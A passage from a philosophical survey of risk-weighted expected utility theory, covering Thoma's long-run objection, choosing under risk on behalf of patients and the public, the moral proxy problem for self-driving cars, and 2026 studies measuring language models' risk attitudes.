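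The article gives $4,004.56 for the hundred tosses, but the difference does not affect Thoma's argument. The value per toss rises because a risk-averse REU maximizer discounts a prospect for its spread, and the spread grows more slowly than the gain. A hundred tosses have a hundred times the average gain of one toss but only ten times the standard deviation. Buchak herself proved that the REU per bet approaches the bet's expected utility as the bet is repeated more times.

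### A lifetime of small bets

Thoma turns this success into an objection. Suppose the colleague faces the toss once a day for a hundred days. He will accept every day if he is resolute and plans the whole series, but refuse every day if he treats each day as a separate problem. Decision theorists commonly hold, as the philosopher James Joyce does, that a choice based on a small-world problem is rational only if the agent has good reason to expect that he would choose the same way in the grand-world problem. Thoma extends this to choices over time, so that the grand-world problem includes every decision the agent will face. The colleague knows that planning further ahead would change his choice, so he is not entitled to consider one day at a time.

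The same holds for everyday choices. In one of Thoma's examples, cycling to work always takes the same time, while the train may be late or may arrive early enough for a coffee. If the utilities match those of Samuelson's bet, an agent with r(p) = p² who plans two days at a time will cycle on both, but one who plans three days at a time will take the train on all three. The two-day planner also switches to the train if the plan includes a choice about a risky lunch, even though the lunch has no effect on the journey.

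Most people expect to face many small risks. Thoma concludes that a resolute REU maximizer who takes them all into account will treat each one approximately as an expected utility maximizer would. When the colleague refuses the single toss, he is probably ignoring the other risks in his life, including those to any retirement savings he holds in stocks.

Thoma presents the step from repeating one bet to combining different bets as partly speculative, but the coin-toss figures support it. The first toss is worth −25, yet the second adds 12.5 to the total and the third adds nearly 22. An agent who already bears an independent risk of the same size therefore has reason to accept the toss, even if they never chose that risk.

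In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result that does not require agents to be resolute. They show that if a person's wealth is already uncertain enough, accepting a bet with a positive average gain stochastically dominates refusing it, meaning that accepting gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given amount of money. Every theory that respects stochastic dominance, including Buchak's, then recommends accepting.

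Their theorem requires only modest uncertainty about wealth. For Samuelson's bet, a standard deviation of about $377 is enough if wealth follows a logistic distribution, which has thicker tails than a normal one. If wealth is normally distributed, averages $100,000 and cannot fall below zero, about $4,600 is enough. Mu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a $100,000 holding in an S&P 500 index fund at about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Anyone with such savings who refuses the bet either violates stochastic dominance or ignores the savings when deciding.

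### The cost of being permissive

A defender of REU theory could let agents decide how far ahead to look. The colleague may then refuse each toss separately, accept them all as a series, or divide them into groups and accept only some. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* Thoma objects that the theory then offers hardly any guidance, since it can approve almost any course of action. It also loses much of its explanatory power, because the risk function no longer describes a stable trait. A very cautious person who looks far ahead may accept a toss that a much bolder person refuses when considering it alone, so we can't predict people's choices from their risk functions.

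Giving up resoluteness has similar consequences. Like Frieda, a sophisticated agent would pay to commit herself, in this case thousands of dollars to be bound to accept every toss. An agent can avoid that loss without being resolute, by declining to pay and then accepting all, some or none of the tosses. If rationality permits all of these options, the same risk function is again compatible with very different behaviour.

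Thoma acknowledges that a person might consistently frame choices in a certain way. If most people habitually consider one risk at a time, REU theory could still describe their behaviour well. But that would not make the habit rational, and Buchak's theory can defend ordinary caution only if it is.

### Does risk aversion survive?

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao gives a similar argument about moral choices. Many people would rather save 400 patients for certain than take an even chance of saving 1,000 or none. But over a hundred independent outbreaks, always taking the gamble has less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain option. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Hayden Wilkinson replies to Thoma and Zhao by examining what such arguments assume.

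One assumption is that REU behaves in the long run as average value does. Wilkinson proves that it does for any continuous risk function when one option has a strictly higher expected value. If the expected values are equal, a risk-averse agent prefers the safer option no matter how many times the choice is repeated. This exception is narrow because any advantage in expected value removes it, and someone who maximizes expected value can pick the safer option in a tie anyway.

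A second assumption is that a life contains enough risky choices. Wilkinson's example is a donation that either cures one person of blindness for certain or has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. An agent with r(p) = p² will favour the gamble only once the choice occurs about 320,000 times, not 11 times as Wilkinson calculates, because each gamble cures only 0.01 more people on average than the certain option, with a standard deviation of about 10. The correction supports Wilkinson's argument, since no donor gives that often. If nothing else of value is at risk, a moderately cautious donor can prefer the certain cure throughout their life.

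Wilkinson also suggests that a more cautious risk function can preserve caution in cases where moderate caution would disappear, and that such functions are not really extreme. That is plausible for the donation but not for Samuelson's bet. An agent with r(p) = pˣ would refuse a series of a hundred tosses only if x were more than 1,000, and would then prefer $50 to a 99% chance of $1 million.

Wilkinson's best point concerns rare choices with very high stakes, such as Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons or a philanthropist's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. However many small risks lie ahead, a large enough risk will outweigh them. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² will face 10,000 of Samuelson's tosses and is offered the same bet with $1 million to lose and $2 million to win. The large bet alone is worth −$250,000 to this agent. The small tosses raise that only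 to about −$246,000, so the agent still refuses, despite an average gain of $500,000.

Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes, but she also says that REU theory offers no real alternative to expected utility theory. Wilkinson is right to reject the second claim, because the two theories still disagree about the most important decisions. But most of the examples that motivate REU theory involve small stakes, and Thoma's objection holds for those. The Allais choices are an exception. Small bets make little difference when millions are at stake, so the case against Buchak there rests on the wider uncertainty in Thoma and Weisberg's model.

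Finally, Wilkinson shows that sophisticated agents, who are not resolute, will often agree with expected value theory too, except near the end of life, when few choices remain. The result of Mu and colleagues also narrows this exception for small bets, since an elderly person's savings may still be uncertain enough to make a favourable bet worth taking.

### Newer formal theories

Other philosophers have changed the formula. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object that REU theory violates betweenness, the requirement that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a random choice between them. For an agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally, a certain $25 is worth the same as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Yet a coin flip between the two is worth only $18.75 (0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75). They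 defend weighted-linear utility theory, which satisfies betweenness and allows people to treat risk differently when gambling with millions than when gambling with loose change.

That flexibility suits the distinction between small and large stakes, but it does not answer Thoma's challenge, which applies to any theory that allows the colleague to refuse one toss and accept a hundred. Such a theory must value a toss differently alone than in a series, so it must explain which description the agent should use.

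Easwaran extends Buchak's formula by allowing infinite weights. An agent can then give absolute priority to the worst possible outcome and still value improvements in the others, so the theory continues to respect stochastic dominance. This kind of caution need not weaken as the number of bets grows. But such an agent will refuse the hundred tosses as well as the single one, because a hundred tosses could lose $10,000, so the theory does not justify the choices of Samuelson's colleague either.

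## Since 2020: modelling agents that take risks for others

In the cases so far, the person who takes a risk also bears it. Thoma's more recent work is about doctors, officials and machines that take risks for other people. We need to know what having an attitude to risk involves before we can say which one a machine should have, because a machine may have no feelings about risk.

### What it takes to have a risk attitude

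Revealed preference theory, which began with a 1938 paper by Samuelson, treats preferences in economics as patterns of choice. Critics object that we can infer an agent's preferences from their choices only if we also know their beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste thinking it is avocado cream. An economist who concludes from this that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions.

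Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such cases show only that economists must consider mental states when they describe the agent's options. If they describe Sam's option as eating what seems to be avocado cream, the preference itself can still be a pattern of choice.

Thoma credits the behavioural reading with keeping economics independent of psychology and making it apply to agents however they reach their decisions. Beck objects that functionalism has the same advantages. Functionalists hold that a preference is an inner state identified by its causal role, not by what it is made of. Thoma had already argued against this view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Someone may drink coffee on most days for the taste, but tea before an important meeting to stay calm. A consistent preference ordering has to rank coffee and tea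 separately for each kind of day, but the person may have only a few simple desires and never form such a ranking.

Both views allow us to ascribe a risk attitude to a machine, because neither requires the machine to feel anxious. But we can't infer an agent's risk attitude from a choice until we know which risks the agent included in its options. For example, the refusal of Samuelson's colleague fits r(p) = p² if he considered the coin toss alone, but it fits no risk function in Buchak's theory if he also had sufficiently uncertain savings in mind.

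### Whose attitude counts?

Suppose a patient values every remaining year of life equally and can have one of two treatments. The first shortens the patient's life by two years for certain. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length. Thoma (2023) uses this case in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* to ask how we should choose for someone else if rationality permits several risk attitudes. A risk-neutral patient takes the second treatment, because it loses only 1.8 years on average. For a patient with the risk function r(p) = p², the second treatment has a value of −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42, which is worse than −2, so that patient takes the first. A doctor who chooses for the patient might be free to use any rational risk attitude, might have to use a particular one, or might have to defer to the patient's.

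Luc Bovens argues that doctors have some freedom to choose more cautiously than their patients would, since they may be unwilling to let a disaster happen under their care. Thoma replies that if doctors may choose which attitude to risk to act on, it is unclear why it may be more cautious than the patient's but not less.

Buchak thinks that when we know a person's attitude to risk we must defer to it, and that otherwise we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She argues that people could complain if we took more risk for them than they would accept, but not if we were too careful. Thoma thinks this asymmetry needs justification, and cites Hecht's argument that a gamble may be a vulnerable person's only chance of a minimally decent life. Buchak has also compared one person's possible futures to different people with competing claims, so that caution becomes concern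 for the worst-off future self. Thoma points out that this would seem to justify caution even for a patient who likes risk. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak presented a single framework for known and unknown attitudes, based on the same comparison.

For Thoma, the case for deference depends on whether attitudes to prospects are ends or means, as it did in Frieda's case. If the patient wants security for its own sake, a doctor who picks the second treatment takes away something the patient values, even if all goes well. But if the patient is cautious only as a way of pursuing years of life, the doctor is still pursuing everything the patient wants.

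Respect for autonomy might require us to defer to someone's risk attitude even then, but it doesn't require us to defer to every habit. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two equally good lettuces. Someone choosing for this shopper wouldn't wrong them by taking the one on the right. A risk attitude may matter more because it is part of someone's character, but a cautious person may be glad to have someone bolder act for them. This is a problem for Buchak, who holds both that risk attitudes are instrumental and that we must defer to them.

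Health economists face the question on a large scale. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. They usually set these fractions by asking people to compare outcomes that involve no risk, and then rank treatments by their average QALYs. Thoma notes that this method is risk neutral whatever the patients' attitudes to risk, so if economists should defer to those attitudes, cost-effectiveness analysis wrongly ignores part of what patients care about.

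In another method, the standard gamble, patients state what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with a condition. This method also assumes risk neutrality. A patient with r(p) = p² who values the condition at 0.64 of full health will state an 80% chance, and the value will be recorded as 0.8. The recorded value is too high because the patient's risk aversion raises the chance they require.

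Deference is harder when a policy affects several people. Suppose Ann has the risk function r(p) = p², Bob is risk neutral, and a coin toss determines how many months of healthy life each person gains under each of two policies.

| Policy | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 100 | 41 | 2 | 41 |

Ann values X at 40 and Y at 2 + 0.25 × 98 = 26.5. Bob values X at 50 and Y at 41. Both prefer X, but Y produces a larger total and a smaller gap between them whichever way the coin lands. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat, whose work Thoma discusses, think conflicts like this give some support to applying a single attitude to risk, either neutral or averse, to everyone.

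The result depends on the order of calculation. If we calculate a policy's value for each person and then add these values, X wins by 90 to 67.5. If we first add up everyone's months for heads and for tails, Y has the higher total in both cases, so it wins with any risk function.

Some philosophers have applied Buchak's cautious default to future people and concluded that preventing human extinction is less desirable than it seems, because humanity's survival might turn out very badly. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future*, Andreas Mogensen objects that respect for others' risk attitudes does not lead to this conclusion. Our choices affect how many people will exist, and no known way of combining people's interests can handle differences in population size while also respecting risk attitudes plausibly when the population is fixed. There may be other reasons for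 caution about the far future, but they would need a separate defence.

### The moral proxy problem

When a machine makes the choice, it may also be unclear whom it is choosing for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car could act for a low-level agent, such as the owner who would otherwise have driven, or for a high-level agent, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, who decides how thousands of cars will drive.

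Designers usually specify an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they achieve the machine's goals, and then program or train the machine to maximize the expected score. Thoma points out that this is expected utility theory on the realist reading. It rules out pure risk aversion, and designers have mostly adopted it without discussing that consequence.

In her first example, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts equally, the team would save 1.5 lives on average at the second accident, so a risk-neutral machine will send it there. It would do so even if the chance of success were 34%, for an average of 1.02 lives. Thoma expects many people to choose the first accident and sees nothing irrational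 or immoral in that. With r(p) = p², the 50% chance of saving three people is worth only 0.75 lives, less than the one life the team is certain to save at the first accident.

A designer might instead have to set one policy for a hundred such choices with independent outcomes. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The actual chance is about 0.04%, since at least 67 of the hundred rescues would have to fail. Even the agent with r(p) = p² now prefers the risky policy, which it values at about 141 lives.

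In the second example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car with two passengers comes up in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes a 0.1% chance of killing both passengers. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma expects many people to stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

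This is an unusual kind of caution. The agent with r(p) = p² would change lanes, and one with r(p) = pˣ would stay only if x is above about 480. An agent with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) would stay because this function gives much more weight to rare disasters than p² does, although it is slightly less cautious about a coin toss.

Over 100,000 independent instances, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.14%, slightly higher than Thoma states. The chance that changing kills more than 250 is about 0.7%.

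The reasoning is the same as for Samuelson's colleague, but here nobody has to be inconsistent. Most drivers will never face such a choice twice, so a machine that acts for them should be as cautious as they are, perhaps through a risk setting that each user can adjust. A manufacturer faces the whole series of choices, in which caution will almost certainly lead to more deaths. Thoma adds that this is not a coordination problem. Owners might all welcome a rule that prevents traffic jams, but under a risk-neutral rule a cautious owner takes a risk they would have refused and gets nothing in return.

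Both answers have drawbacks. If machines act for their users, designers have to disregard deaths they can foresee. If machines act for manufacturers or regulators, they will sometimes do what thoughtful people would reject, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make.

Thoma finds support for the low-level answer in liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not impose one reasonable view on people who hold another. Users may also feel responsible for an accident they witness, and that is a heavy burden if they had no influence over the machine's choice. But it is partly luck whose car ends up in a dangerous situation, so it may be fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible than the unlucky owner.

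The conflict is also a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility. If cars are cautious for their owners' sake, designers can object to being blamed for the extra deaths, and if cars are risk neutral for the public's sake, owners can object to being blamed for a choice they would not have made. Thoma thinks anyone who bears responsibility has some claim to have the decision framed from their perspective, and no single design can satisfy all these claims. She grants that owners decide whether to use the car and may know how it will behave, but thinks they can still resist blame for a policy that makes sense only across many cars.

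The perspective of the people at risk supports risk neutrality even in a single case. Someone who knows only that they are one of the four people the team might save has a 25% chance of rescue if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the second. Each person either survives or does not, so every reasonable risk attitude favours the higher chance. The same reasoning favours changing lanes, which reduces the average risk to the three people involved from 0.1% to about 0.067%. This weakens the appeal to liberal neutrality, because the reasonable disagreement is among people deciding about others' lives.

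### When machines share an error

The argument for high-level risk neutrality assumes that outcomes are independent, and Thoma does not consider what happens if they are not. Machines that run the same software may make the same mistakes. Suppose the hundred rescues at the second accident all succeed or fail together, depending on whether the machines make a shared error. The risky policy then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The average is still 150, but the agent with r(p) = p² values the policy at 75 lives and prefers to save 100 for certain. Repeating the choice in this case raises the stakes without reducing the risk, so a cautious designer has the same reason to play safe as a person who faces the choice once.

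Weaker dependence makes less difference. If there is a 10% chance that a shared error determines the outcome of every rescue, and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance of saving nobody is 5% however many rescues there are. The same agent still values the risky policy at about 129 lives, and would switch to the safe one only if the chance of a shared outcome were nearly 40%.

Designers can also reduce the dependence. If three independently built systems each handle a third of the rescues, the risky policy is worth about 103 lives to this agent, even if each system's rescues all succeed or all fail together. High-level agents therefore have good reason to be risk neutral about errors that average out, but not about errors that all their machines share.

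### How language models take risks

In 2024, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán examined how the risk attitudes of AI agents should relate to those of their users. Several studies from 2026 measure the risk attitudes that language models display.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles, and compared their answers with those of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff. Among the leading models of 2025, reasoning models' answers correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, and conversational models' answers at less than 0.5. For people the correlation was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much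 of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models then chose very differently, although the underlying gambles were the same. As Thoma's account of revealed preference would lead us to expect, we can't infer a single risk attitude from the models' choices unless we know how they represent their options.

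In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered newer models a choice between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated the amount at which each model switched to the sure option. A switch at 9.5 indicates risk neutrality, and a lower figure indicates caution. The models chose for themselves, for a human or for another AI, and had to estimate the recipient's preferences in the last two cases.

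| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves, and the other four made no clear distinction. In 13 realistic scenarios, most of the newer models just compared averages. Among GPT answers that favoured the higher average, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral about gambles worth $10 on average but would give up about 8% of the average for certainty when the average was $10 million.

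Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the scenarios. In one, it had to choose a fund for teachers' pensions, and in a sample answer it chose a certain return of 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would harm pensioners more than a surplus would help them. That reason appeals to the diminishing value of money, so the choice is not evidence of pure risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two, and that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

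Most of these models already behave much like proxies for high-level agents, apparently as a by-product of how they reach their answers. The long-run argument gives this behaviour some support, since one model may answer similar questions for many users. But the argument fails when one mistake affects all those users at once, as a mistake in the model's estimates would.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing between investments. The models had to answer in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so they could not write out any calculations. This may explain part of the difference, because Mikaelson and colleagues also found early models more cautious when they had to answer without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster then retrained an open model to have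 particular risk attitudes, and its choices closely matched the targets. Designers could therefore offer the adjustable risk settings that Thoma's low-level answer calls for.

Such a setting requires information about the user. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their choices in 13 new pairs with 74% accuracy from their earlier choices and 71% from their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it achieved with the instructions. Using choices instead of instructions improved accuracy most for people who often showed Allais-type patterns. These people were also harder to predict by either method. When participants decided which kind of information to give the AI, they picked the more accurate one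 about as often as they would have by chance.

This suggests that people reveal their risk attitudes somewhat better by choosing than by describing them. But an AI that learns from single choices also learns how those choices were framed. If it refused each bet because Samuelson's colleague had refused a single one, it would turn down a series of a hundred bets that he had said he would accept.
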